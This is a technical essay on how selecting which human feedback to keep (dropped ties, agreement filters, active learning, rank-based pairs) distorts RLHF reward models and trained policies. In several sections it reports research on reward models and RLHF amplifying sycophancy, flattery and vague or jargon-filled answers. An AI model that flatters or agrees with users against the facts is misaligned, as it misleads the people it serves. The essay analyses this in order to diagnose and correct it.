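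Overlapping reports can still satisfy CAR if the question is chosen at random before anyone looks at the answer. Suppose software tosses a coin for each of the 1,000 answers to decide whether to ask the reviewer about fault 1 or fault 2. About 500 answers get the question about fault 1. The reviewer says yes to 150 of them, and 50 of those 150 (33%) have both faults, so naive conditioning is now correct.

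Each of these questions divides the states into cells that do not overlap, called a partition, and the reviewer reports the cell that contains the truth. There can be any number of partitions, and the lottery can favour some over others, as long as it does not depend on the true state. Jaeger shows that these processes are exactly those that satisfy a stronger condition, coarsening completely at random.

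Coarsening completely at random is a less strict condition than its name suggests. In the earlier example, doctors perform a second test only if the first is positive. The second result is not MCAR, but the observations are coarsened completely at random because they all come from a single partition. That partition has one cell for a negative first test and one for each result of the second test after a positive first.

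Some processes satisfy CAR but are not random choices among partitions. One example is the evaluator who tosses a coin to decide which of the two wrong answers to reject, whatever the model picked. The report "B is wrong" is the set {A, C}. Any partition containing {A, C} must also contain {B}, which is the report "B is correct", and this evaluator never gives that report.

Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, describe a procedure that covers these cases too, using uniform multicovers. A uniform multicover is a collection of sets, possibly with repeats, in which every state belongs to exactly k of the sets. A partition is a uniform multicover with k = 1. The reports "A is wrong", "B is wrong" and "C is wrong" form one with k = 2, since two of them are true whichever answer is correct. The evaluator reports one of the k sets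 that contain the true state, each with equal probability. Gill and Grünwald prove that every process satisfying CAR is equivalent to drawing one of finitely many uniform multicovers at random and then following this procedure. Some of these multicovers are very complicated, because the largest k that may be necessary grows exponentially with the number of states. Their construction reaches k = 34 with nine states and k = 10,946 with 21.

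How much weight such processes deserve depends partly on how easily they stop satisfying CAR. An evaluator might draw one of the three statements at random, report it if it is true, and otherwise draw again. Jaeger calls this procedure "propose and test", and a general version of it can produce every process that satisfies CAR. In this example, CAR holds if each statement is equally likely to be drawn. But if the evaluator draws "B is wrong" 40% of the time and the other two 30% each, the report "A is wrong" has a 50% chance when B is correct and a 43% chance when C is correct. After hearing it, the learner should give C a probability of 46%, not 50%.

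A lottery among partitions avoids this weakness because it satisfies CAR whatever its probabilities are. Jaeger proves that only coarsening completely at random is robust in this sense. He also proves that no other kind of coarsening can satisfy CAR without using more information about the true state than the final report reveals. The evaluator who draws statements uses such extra information. After drawing "B is wrong" and finding it false, the evaluator knows that B is correct but reports only "A is wrong" or "C is wrong".

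Gill and Grünwald accept the theorem but question this notion of robustness. They think equal chances occur naturally, since coins and dice produce them and are not usually made by fine-tuning a device that could have had any bias. They concede that their own procedure no longer satisfies CAR if the coin is biased.

For feedback, Jaeger's worry seems the more relevant one whenever people make the choice. Software could pick fairly among true reports, if it knew which ones were true. A person who has to reject one of two wrong answers will probably pick the more obvious mistake, and the chance of rejecting B then depends on what the other wrong answer is. In any case, Gill and Grünwald agree that processes which satisfy CAR without being completely at random will be very rare in practice. They add that anyone who does not believe in CAR has no option but to start modelling the selection process.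 (Whether the reports themselves can reveal a failure of CAR is a matter for the discussion of detection.)

### When evaluators report probabilities

Evaluators are often unsure, and some forms let them say how unsure. If they give a probability for each cell of a partition, the standard way to update is Jeffrey conditioning. It conditions on each cell in turn and averages the results, using the evaluator's probabilities as weights:

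new P(V) = α₁ × P(V | U₁) + … + αₙ × P(V | Uₙ)

Here U₁ to Uₙ are the cells and α₁ to αₙ are the probabilities that the evaluator gave them. Suppose the reviewer of the 1,000 answers gives one answer an 80% probability of having fault 1. Fault 2 occurs in 1/3 of the answers with fault 1 and in 2/7 of those without it. The new probability that this answer has fault 2 is 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/7, or about 32%.

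Grünwald and Halpern show that this update is correct under a version of CAR that applies within each cell. Among answers with fault 1, the reviewer must be equally likely to say "80%" whether or not fault 2 is present, and the same must be true among answers without fault 1. A reviewer who feels surer about fault 1 when fault 2 is also present violates this condition, even if exactly 80% of the answers that get an 80% have fault 1. So asking everyone the same question guaranteed a correct update when reviewers answered yes or no, but it doesn't here. Grünwald and Halpern also prove that, however often each report occurs, some process with those frequencies satisfies the condition, so a correct update is still possible.

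Jeffrey conditioning does not apply when a reviewer gives separate probabilities for faults that can occur together, such as 70% for fault 1 and 40% for fault 2. A more general method, minimum relative entropy, selects the probability distribution closest to the learner's current one from all those that match the report. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which RLHF also uses to keep a policy near its starting model. When the report gives probabilities for a partition, the two methods give the same result.

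When faults overlap, minimum relative entropy almost never gives the right answer. Grünwald and Halpern consider a reviewer who might make either of two reports, each giving one probability for fault 1 and one for fault 2. The method can be correct for both reports only if, in each of them, updating on one of the probabilities already produces the other. The example report of 70% for fault 1 and 40% for fault 2 doesn't meet this condition, because updating on the 70% alone gives 32% for fault 2, and updating on the 40% alone gives 30% for fault 1. Almost every other pair of probabilities also fails to meet it.

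Conditional remarks cause similar trouble. The best-known case is the Judy Benjamin problem, in which a lost soldier gets an incomplete radio message about where she might be. In a feedback version, half of all answers are sound, a quarter have a factual error and a quarter have a reasoning error. An evaluator says, "I can't tell whether this answer is sound, but if it isn't, the odds are 3 to 1 that the error is in the reasoning." Updating by minimum relative entropy raises the probability that the answer is sound from 50% to 53%. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a factual error would raise it by the same amount, and any odds except even ones would raise it to some degree. As in the Monty Hall example, the learner can predict the increase without knowing which kind of error the evaluator will call more likely.

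Grünwald and Halpern favour an analysis in which the probability that the answer is sound stays at 50%. Grove and Halpern had earlier obtained this result by specifying a protocol for the message. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld had already shown that, under very weak conditions, no protocol would justify the value that minimum relative entropy gives.

Minimum relative entropy does work well for averages over many cases. If an evaluator reports that 10,000 answers had a mean score of 3.8, the method gives almost the same result as conditioning with the full protocol, provided the mean covers all 10,000 answers and not only the ones somebody chose to score.

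## How an ignored selection process becomes part of the reward

When developers ignore a selection process that depends on the labels, Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the resulting error. We have already seen that selection multiplies the share of positive labels by P(S = 1 | x, L = 1) / P(S = 1 | x). The same holds for negative labels, with L = 0. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(S = 1 | x), so the odds among kept items are the true odds times

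P(S = 1 | x, L = 1) / P(S = 1 | x, L = 0)

This fraction is the selection ratio, the chance of keeping an item if its label is positive divided by the chance if its label is negative. Taking logarithms gives

log-odds among kept items = true log-odds + log(selection ratio)

*Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2014) derives this formula for logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. The formula also applies to rewards because training a reward model is logistic regression on reward differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Naive conditioning therefore adds the log of the selection ratio to the reward difference that reflects people's actual preferences.

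In the flattering chatbot example, the selection ratio is 2 for flattering answers (10% against 5%) and 0.4 for correcting ones (2% against 5%). Multiplying the true odds by these ratios raises them from 2/3 to 4/3 for flattering answers and lowers them from 3/2 to 3/5 for correcting ones, which gives the 57% and 37.5% in the ratings. Correcting answers should lead by 0.81 in log-odds, but they trail by 0.80.

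### When the ratio is constant

In the MAR case the ratio is 1, which adds nothing because log 1 = 0. Any other constant ratio adds the same amount to every log-odds, which changes the model's intercept but not the effects of the features.

In case-control studies, epidemiologists recruit sick people at a higher rate than healthy people. Suppose 100 people in a population of 100,000 have a disease, and researchers recruit all of them along with 100 of the 99,900 healthy people. A sick person is then 999 times as likely to be recruited as a healthy one, so the selection ratio is 999. A logistic regression on these 200 people overstates everyone's log-odds of disease by about 6.9, the natural log of 999. In large enough studies of this kind, the regression still gets the effect of each risk factor right, and epidemiologists rely on this.

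The same benefit applies to a reward model trained on thumbs up and down. If users were twice as likely to rate good answers as bad ones, for both flattering and correcting answers, the ratings would show 57% approval for flattering answers and 75% for correcting ones. Both figures are too high, but the gap in log-odds is still 0.81. If the reward is the log-odds of a thumbs up, the trained policy is unaffected, because it depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. This holds even if the ratio varies from prompt to prompt.

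For comparisons, L = 1 means the first answer wins, so a constant ratio above 1 favours whichever answer comes first. If software randomizes the order, each answer gets this advantage equally often and the error cancels. But if a new model's answer always comes first, the reward model will learn to score whatever distinguishes the new model's writing higher.

*Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression* (Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter, 2015) shows which estimates stay correct under other kinds of selection. If selection depends on the outcome and one feature, the estimated effect of that feature is generally wrong, but the estimated effects of the other features are still correct. That feature's effect is also estimated correctly if the probability of selection is the product of two factors, one that does not depend on the outcome and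 one that does not depend on the feature. For example, users might rate flattering answers three times as often as correcting ones and, within each type, rate good answers twice as often as bad ones. These labels are missing not at random (MNAR), but the estimated gap between the two types is still correct because good answers are favored by the same ratio in both.

All this assumes that the model can represent the true log-odds. A misspecified model cannot, and then even a constant ratio can distort the estimates. Fithian and Hastie invent a disease for which eating oatmeal raises the risk of people with a family history and lowers everyone else's. Their regression allows oatmeal only one effect for everyone. Fitting it to the whole population gives an estimate that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4, because most cases have a family history. The estimate falls to 0.44 when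 the regression is fitted to equal numbers of cases and controls. A reward model has the same problem if it can give flattery only one value for both medical questions and small talk. Bartlett and colleagues expect such errors to be small when the misspecification is mild.

### When the ratio varies with a feature

If the ratio depends on a feature of the answer, such as flattery, length or bulleted lists, the reward model learns the log of that ratio as a reward for the feature.

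The kept data determine only the product of the true odds and the ratio, not each one separately, so the chatbot's ratings could not show whether 40% or 57% of flattering answers were good. If analysts know the ratio, they can remove its effect by subtracting its logarithm from the estimated log-odds. Fithian and Hastie deliberately shrink large datasets by keeping mainly the examples whose labels are improbable under a preliminary model, and then correct for this selection.

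Developers rarely know the ratio, and the influence of style is hard to interpret even without selection effects. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where visitors compare chatbots, warns that longer, more confident or emoji-filled answers may win without containing better information, and that this effect is hard to separate from genuine preference.

### What optimization does to the error

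Suppose developers are twice as likely to keep a comparison when the answer with some feature wins than when it loses. The learned reward for the feature is then too high by log 2, about 0.69. The ideal policy divides reward gaps by β, so its odds of giving one answer over another are the starting model's odds times (preference odds)^(1/β), as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Doubling the preference odds therefore multiplies the trained policy's odds by 2^(1/β), which is 2 at β = 1 and 1,024 at β = 0.1. If annotators were indifferent to the feature and 1% of the starting model's answers had it, 2% of the trained policy's answers would have it at β = 1, and 91% at β = 0.1.

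This may happen even if raters really dislike the feature. If answers with the feature truly win 40% of the time, training on the complete data at β = 0.1 would cut the odds of showing it to about a sixtieth of their original value. With the selection ratio of 2, training instead multiplies the odds by about 18.

The factor of 1,024 assumes that the reward model has enough data and flexibility to fit the kept log-odds exactly, and that the policy reaches the ideal solution. It also assumes that the ratio is 2 for every pair in which only one answer has the feature, and 1 for all other pairs. The error is then a difference between two rewards, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent. If the ratio depended on the pair in a more complicated way, the model would be misspecified and the error would spread to other features. Actual training runs meet none of these assumptions perfectly, so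 1,024 is not a forecast of their results.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes similar idealizations and gets a more general result. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the starting model's answers, the behaviour is positively correlated with e^(r/β). (The paper's β is the inverse of the one here.) Under weak optimization (large β), the average reward determines whether the behaviour becomes more common, but under strong optimization (small β), a few very high rewards can determine it. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 0, while 95% of agreeing answers have a reward of −0.1 and 5% have a reward of 1. At β = 10, training makes agreeing answers slightly rarer because their average reward is lower. At β = 0.1, it multiplies their odds by about 1,100.

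Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the reward predicts sycophancy. They took prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and decreased on the rest. They attribute the problem to raters who favour agreement, but their account of amplification does not depend on where the error in the reward came from, so an error of the same size caused by the selection of training feedback would have the same effect.

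### Keeping only the pairs on which people agree

The same formula applies to filters that developers run after labelling. Suppose n annotators judge each pair independently, each preferring answer a to answer b with probability p, and developers keep only unanimous pairs. All n annotators choose a with probability p^n and b with probability (1 − p)^n, so the odds of a among the kept pairs are one annotator's odds, p/(1 − p), raised to the power n. The selection ratio in the formula is (p/(1 − p))^(n − 1), because one annotator's label survives only if the other n − 1 agree.

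The filter therefore multiplies every reward difference by n. With n = 3, a 70% preference appears as 92.7% (0.343 against 0.027).

The ranking of the answers stays the same, and because the ideal policy depends on the rewards only through r/β, the effect on the policy is the same as dividing β by 3. A developer who tunes β by looking at the results may cancel this effect without noticing it. But no single β cancels it if code gets five annotators per pair and casual chat gets three. Raising β also doesn't correct the rewards themselves, so to anyone who reads them as a measure of opinion, a 30% minority still looks like 7%.

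The problem is worse if the second opinion comes from a judge with different preferences, because the filter then adds that judge's log-odds to the annotators' own. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an existing reward model as the judge. They kept a pair only if this model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one, which was true of 70–80% of pairs in four of the five datasets they studied. A reward model gives the same scores every time, so every surviving label agrees with it. The original annotators still influence which pairs survive, but not which answer is marked as better in those pairs.

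### Ties and margins

The effect of dropping ties depends on how they arise. Chen and colleagues use two classical extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that allow for them. In the Rao–Kupper model, annotators declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. In the Davidson model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. Here is what happens to a true reward gap of 1 if equally good answers tie half the time:

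| Model of ties | Learned gap if developers drop ties | Learned gap if annotators must choose, and toss a coin on ties |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Rao–Kupper | 1.47 | 0.77 |

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) prove in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that forcing a choice always shrinks the gap under the Rao–Kupper model, which is the result in the bottom right. Dropping ties is harmless under the Davidson model but exaggerates the gap under the Rao–Kupper model. Compared with forcing a choice, dropping ties about doubles the gap under both models. With these settings, the Davidson model is mathematically identical to two independent forced choices that count as a tie when they differ, so dropping its ties is equivalent to the earlier agreement filter, which keeps a comparison only when two annotators agree.

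Ties are also more common in close contests. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the size of the winning margin in votes between pairs of models on Chatbot Arena. Dropping ties therefore removes mostly close contests, and with them the evidence that some differences don't matter. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that standard Bradley–Terry reward models often assign sizeable reward gaps to tied pairs. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) add ties instead. They rewrite a preferred answer so that only irrelevant features change, then pick the winner at random. Training on such pairs makes a model rely less on those features.

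A margin threshold keeps a pair only if one answer seemed clearly better. Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Llama 3, who trained with DPO on pairs labelled "significantly better" or "better" and discarded those with similar responses. If the noise in annotators' judgements follows the logistic distribution that underlies the Bradley–Terry model, a threshold has the same effect as dropping Rao–Kupper ties, and it can at most double a reward gap, however strict it is. If the noise is normally distributed, the gap can grow without limit. Discarding every pair with a perceived difference below two standard deviations of the noise would turn a 69% preference into a 91% preference.

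A margin threshold selects data by the score behind the label, unlike the harmless selection in case-control studies, which depends only on the label. *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* shows that this difference matters in epidemiology too, because estimated odds ratios are biased when the chance of being observed depends on a continuous measurement that researchers have turned into a yes-or-no outcome. The bias is very small when that dependence is weak.

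### Keeping only outputs that pass a check

Developers often sample solutions from a model, run a test on each, and train on those that pass. The selection ratio is then infinite because no failures are kept. The remaining data are useful only as examples to imitate, since they cannot be used to estimate how likely an answer is to pass.

The filter also changes the mix of prompts, because each prompt's share of the kept data is proportional to its original share times its pass rate. If 1,000 easy prompts have a pass rate of 90% and 1,000 hard ones have a pass rate of 10%, sampling once per prompt leaves about 900 easy solutions and 100 hard ones. Hard prompts therefore fall from half of the data to a tenth.

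Imperfect tests make this worse. Suppose instead that the model solves 90% of the easy prompts and 10% of the hard ones, and that the test passes every correct solution and 5% of the wrong ones. Wrong solutions then make up less than 1% of the kept solutions to easy prompts, but 31% of those to hard prompts, where an average of 10 correct and 4.5 wrong solutions pass per 100 attempts.

Pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one changes the mix of prompts differently, by favoring those the model solves about half the time. With two samples per prompt, the chance of getting such a pair is 50% when the model's success rate is 50%, and 18% when it is 10% or 90%. Prompts that the model always or never solves contribute no pairs.

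### The case for filtering

Developers filter labels because they are noisy, and noise also distorts rewards. If annotators record the wrong choice 20% of the time, a true 90% preference appears in the data as 74%. Keeping only the comparisons on which two annotators agree brings it back to 89%. An agreement filter can therefore undo a distortion when people disagree by mistake, but create one when they disagree because their tastes differ.

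Filtering often improves a policy's performance on benchmarks. Chen and colleagues found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translation and summarization worse, though it kept the policy closer to the starting model. Djuhera and colleagues filtered five public datasets and combined them into a mixture called UltraMix. It is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five, and raised the average score on 14 benchmarks from 54.0 to 56.0 for a Llama model and from 59.6 to 62.1 for a Qwen model.

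Filtering by quality and reward can also change the mix of prompts, as it did in UltraMix. The first version, filtered this way, did worse than TuluDPO on instruction following and coding. Information-seeking prompts made up 28.5% of it and reasoning prompts 5.8%, compared with 48.6% and 19.0% of TuluDPO. Djuhera and colleagues then added 20,000 examples, relaxing their quality standard for some of them, and the final version beat TuluDPO on these benchmarks too. The overall gain therefore comes partly from correcting the filter's effect on the prompt mix.

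In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate how reliable each annotator is, infer the most likely true preference for each pair, drop inferred ties, and give more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. On MultiPref, a dataset with several judgements per pair, this method raised a Llama model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6% but lowered a Qwen model's from 78.2% to 77.1%. Simply removing the pairs that annotators felt least confident about raised the Llama model's win rate to 45.2%, but slightly lowered its raw win rate on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. The full method classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging. It assumes that each pair has one true preference, which may not hold when annotators' tastes differ.

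Some filters have little effect. In *RENEW* (2026), which trains models of puzzle environments from preferences, including or excluding ties made only small and inconsistent differences.

These results are good evidence that filtering can improve a policy, but they only weakly support the claim that the rewards match what people prefer. This is because exaggerated reward gaps can raise benchmark scores, and AI judges like those used by Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 may share the filter's biases.

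### Skewed rewards in practice

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how far reward models depart from human judgement on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, they compared the choices of four reward models with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs of answers.

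Across all five features, the models preferred the rewritten answer in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in about 40%. Disagreement exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. It was lowest for list formatting, at around 15%, because people liked the lists too. On average, the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's.

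All four models had learned from the same preference dataset, Skywork, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the features in a sample of 2,500 training pairs. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. If a reward model learned a reward for each feature that exactly reproduced these odds, a policy trained at β = 0.1 would multiply its odds of using lists by about 600 and its odds of using jargon by about 6.

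The researchers then fine-tuned the models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature. This cut disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and left scores on the original RewardBench almost unchanged. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, which the models had not favoured more than people did.

Causes other than selection can produce such skews even in complete data. People may like a feature, as they did with lists. A feature may also correlate with quality in the training answers, for example if better models write more lists. Moya and colleagues note that reliance on irrelevant features can persist with unlimited data from the same source. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' condition while working can shift their labels in a consistent direction. In its example the shift is only from 50% to 53%, but at β =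 0.1 that would more than triple the trained odds. The labels also may not be human. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the chosen answers in Skywork as human choices, while *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) lists the same dataset as synthetic.

Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test any selection mechanism, and their training figures fit more than one explanation. The answer with jargon would win 54.4% of the time if annotators slightly preferred jargon, or if they were indifferent and the dataset's compilers were 19% more likely to keep a pair when that answer had won.

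## Choosing which answers to compare

Filters act on existing labels. Developers make an earlier selection when they choose which answers to send for labelling. The labels do not exist yet, so they cannot influence that choice. This rules out the most direct kind of bias, but the choice can still affect what a model learns.

Software often chooses which answers to compare. Active learning trains a model on the labels collected so far, then uses it to pick the unlabelled cases whose labels are predicted to improve it most. When the labels are preferences, these cases are often pairs where the model cannot predict which answer annotators will prefer. Annotators label the pairs, the model is updated, and the cycle repeats.

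### Why the choice drops out of the likelihood

The software picks each case using only the pool and the labels it already has. The probability of everything on record is therefore

P(x₁) × P(L₁ | x₁, θ) × P(x₂ | x₁, L₁) × P(L₂ | x₂, θ) × …

The factors for the software's choices do not contain θ, so they do not affect which value of θ maximizes the likelihood. The labels are therefore missing at random (MAR).

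Suppose people like answers a and b equally in each of 100 pairs. Software requests one label for every pair, then a second label for each pair where a lost. On average, a wins 50 of the first labels and 25 of the 50 second ones. Its overall win rate is 75 out of 150, or 50%, which is correct even though only the pairs a lost were labeled again. But if the developers had replaced each first label with the second, a would have won 75 of 100, because they would have chosen which labels to discard after seeing the results.

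The physicist David MacKay applied this reasoning to active learning in 1992. According to *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021), MacKay noticed that selective sampling might cause bias but dismissed the worry by appealing to the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence about θ in a dataset is in its likelihood.

The argument holds only if analysts keep all the data that informed the choice. *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt You* (2026), a paper on astronomical surveys, shows that astronomers need not model how they chose which events to observe again, provided they condition on all the data used in that decision. A chatbot developer could easily break this rule. Suppose software asks users to compare two answers only if they have complained about one of them, and the dataset omits the complaints. The labels are then missing not at random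 (MNAR), because the choice depended on users' opinions in a way that the recorded data does not account for.

### The average loss is still biased

Developers usually train a model by minimizing its average loss on the labelled cases, as a stand-in for its average loss on the whole population. Active learning makes the first average an unreliable estimate of the second because it selects unusual and difficult cases to label.

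Imagine a pool of ten pairs. A reward model has a loss of 1 on two hard pairs and 0.1 on eight easy ones, so its average loss is 0.28. If software requests one label, picking each hard pair with probability 30% and each easy pair with probability 5%, the expected loss on the labelled pair is 0.64. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by weighting. If the pool has N items and the software requests M labels, the m-th label gets the weight

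1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

where q is the probability with which the software picked that item at that step. With a single label this reduces to 1/(N × q), which is 1/3 for a hard pair and 2 for an easy one. The expected weighted loss is then 0.6 × 1/3 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.28, as it should be.

The formula is more complicated for later labels because the software does not pick the same item twice, so each new pick represents only the items still in the pool. Weighting every pick by 1/(N × q) would give the wrong answer even with unlimited data. Farquhar and colleagues first built a simpler estimator, PURE, which adds the known losses of earlier picks to each new estimate. It is unbiased, but it gives early labels too much influence. If software picks 50 items from a pool of 100 purely at random, PURE gives the first a weight of 1.49 and the last a weight of 0.51.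 The formula above, LURE, gives all 50 a weight of 1.

Both estimators need overlap, so software that always takes the top-scoring item would have to pick at random occasionally.

Removing the bias does not always produce a better model. In linear regression, the weights brought the fitted line close to the line that labels for the entire pool would have given. The researchers also trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognize handwritten digits, using a dataset with unbalanced classes and some wrong labels. The weights made this network's loss on new images slightly but significantly worse, and accuracy fell a little more. In variants with pictures of clothing, balanced classes or a different training method, results with the weights were similar to or slightly worse than results without them.

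Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to a second bias, from overfitting. A flexible model fits its training data better than new data, so its training loss is too low. Active learning makes the training loss too high because it chooses hard cases. In the network, the two errors were about the same size and partly cancelled, so correcting the active learning bias exposed the overfitting bias. The correction helped with linear regression because linear regression barely overfits.

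A large reward model probably resembles the network more than the regression, although these experiments did not involve preferences. The case for weighting is stronger when developers use actively chosen comparisons to measure a finished reward model's accuracy, because then there is no overfitting for the bias to cancel. Few researchers seem to have considered either use. Farquhar and colleagues checked 15 highly cited papers on active learning for images and found that only two mentioned the bias and neither corrected it.

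### When the model cannot fit every comparison

The likelihood argument also assumes that some value of θ describes the truth. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, MacKay (1992) acknowledged that his criteria for choosing data depend on a correct set of hypotheses, and that this "may prove to be their main weakness". When the model is misspecified, no value of θ is true, and the value that fits best depends on which mix of cases was chosen.

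*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the curve y = x² and a model limited to straight lines through the origin. If the points are spread evenly from x = 0 to x = 10, the best-fitting line predicts 75 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 5, it predicts 37.5. A model of the form βx² would predict 100 from either set of points.

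In their simulations, active learning caused bias when the model was too simple to represent the truth, but not otherwise. The bias grew as the model became more misspecified and shrank when the model assumed noisier data. In this kind of linear regression, the most informative points don't depend on the labels, so the software could choose them all in advance and cause the same bias. A simulated preference-learning experiment showed the same pattern.

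The Bradley–Terry model is misspecified whenever preferences go round in a circle. Suppose users compare a short answer (A), a friendly one (B) and a thorough one (C). 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. A reward model has to give each answer a single number, so it cannot represent all three facts. With plenty of accurate labels, what it learns depends on which pairs the developers chose:

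| Pairs labelled | A's reward minus B's | B's reward minus C's | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 0.41 | 0.41 | A, B, C |
| B–C and C–A | −0.81 | 0.41 | B, C, A |
| All three equally | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |
| All three, but half as many labels on C–A | 0.10 | 0.10 | A, B, C |

A model trained on the first dataset ranks A best, and one trained on the second ranks it worst. The first model predicts that 69% of users prefer A to C, but only 40% do. If the starting model wrote all three answers equally often, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 would write A about 3,300 times as often as C. A still comes first in the last row, where every pair has labels, so missing pairs are only part of the problem. In that case, the policy would write A about seven times as often as C.

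A population can have circular preferences even if none of its users do. Suppose 20% of users rank the answers A, B, C, another 20% rank them B, C, A, and another 20% rank them C, A, B. The remaining 40% have no preference and choose at random. The first and third groups prefer A to B, which is 40% of all users, and half of the random choices add another 20%, so A is chosen over B 60% of the time. By the same calculation, B is chosen over C and C over A 60% of the time. This is Condorcet's paradox, known in voting theory since the eighteenth century.

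The combined preferences of a mixed population can violate the Bradley–Terry model even when they contain no cycle. Suppose half of all users follow the model exactly and prefer A to B with probability 90% and B to C with probability 90%, so they prefer A to C with probability 99%. The other half are indifferent. Across all users, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70%, and A beats C 74%. A reward model trained only on the first two pairs would predict that A beats C 84% of the time.

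Reusing the data adds to the problem, because comparisons chosen to inform one model may not suit another. Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier work which found that active learning ties a dataset to the algorithm that chose it, and that datasets often stay in use longer than the algorithms.

### Does active selection produce better models?

Developers might accept some bias if active selection gave them a better policy for the same number of labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports that active selection does make better use of labels, but warns that the system may amplify biases in its prompts, annotators or judges.

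Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found little benefit from active selection in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They studied online DPO, in which the current policy keeps writing new answers and an AI judge labels some of the pairs. Their active method picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, and then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. When they trained a small Qwen model with a strong reward model as judge, active and random selection both produced policies that beat the starting model in about 50–60% of comparisons, with no significant difference between them. Active selection took about 20 times as long per round. The researchers suggest that the policy's own answers are already so informative that a random sample is hard to improve on.

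Active selection did help in some runs that were prone to collapse. When the team trained Gemma-2B to be harmless with a safety-specific judge, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. High win rates could occur despite such damage. With a weak judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than ten points. The largest model in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, and the team tried only one active method.

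*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several algorithms on control tasks, such as navigating a maze. In most tasks with simulated labels, the paper's active method matched or beat the other algorithms. But with labels from crowd workers, no algorithm learned more from actively chosen comparisons than from random ones. The paper's method assumes a single annotator, so disagreement between workers may have contributed, though the experiment did not isolate the cause.

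The choice of pairs can also change how much an AI judge's errors affect the reward model. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that active selection changes the mix of comparisons, and that the harm depends on how the judge's errors correlate with the features in the reward. For example, suppose a judge overrates long answers, but only to medical questions, which are 5% of all prompts. If the selection software rates medical questions as hard and takes half its pairs from them, a reward model with a single weight for length across all topics will learn roughly half of the judge's error instead of a twentieth.

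### Choosing pairs by rank

Another common approach is to rank several answers to a prompt and keep a pair from particular places in the ranking, such as the best and the worst. Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso call this rank-dependent coarsening in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017). The process picks positions regardless of which answers occupy them, and the dataset records only the order of the answers in those positions.

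This usually violates coarsening at random (CAR). If an annotator ranks three answers and developers keep only the best and worst, they record "A beats B" when the ranking is A, C, B but not when it is A, B, C, even though A beats B in both.

To calculate the effect, Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings. An annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to each answer's strength, then picks a favourite from the rest in the same way, and so on. In their example, the strengths of A, B and C are 14, 5 and 1. They work out what happens if developers keep only the top two answers, and the same method gives the result for best against worst:

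| Preference | True share | Keeping first and second | Keeping first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73.7% | 71.4% | 87.5% |
| A over C | 93.3% | 76.0% | 97.8% |
| B over C | 83.3% | 55.9% | 86.4% |

Keeping the top two shrinks the gaps between answers, while keeping the best and worst widens them. The best-worst rule, for instance, raises the odds of A over B from 2.8 to 7. At β = 0.1, this would make the ideal policy's odds of writing A instead of B about 9,500 times too high. Checking how well the reward model fits the data would not reveal the problem, because with three answers the selected comparisons still fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but with the wrong strengths.

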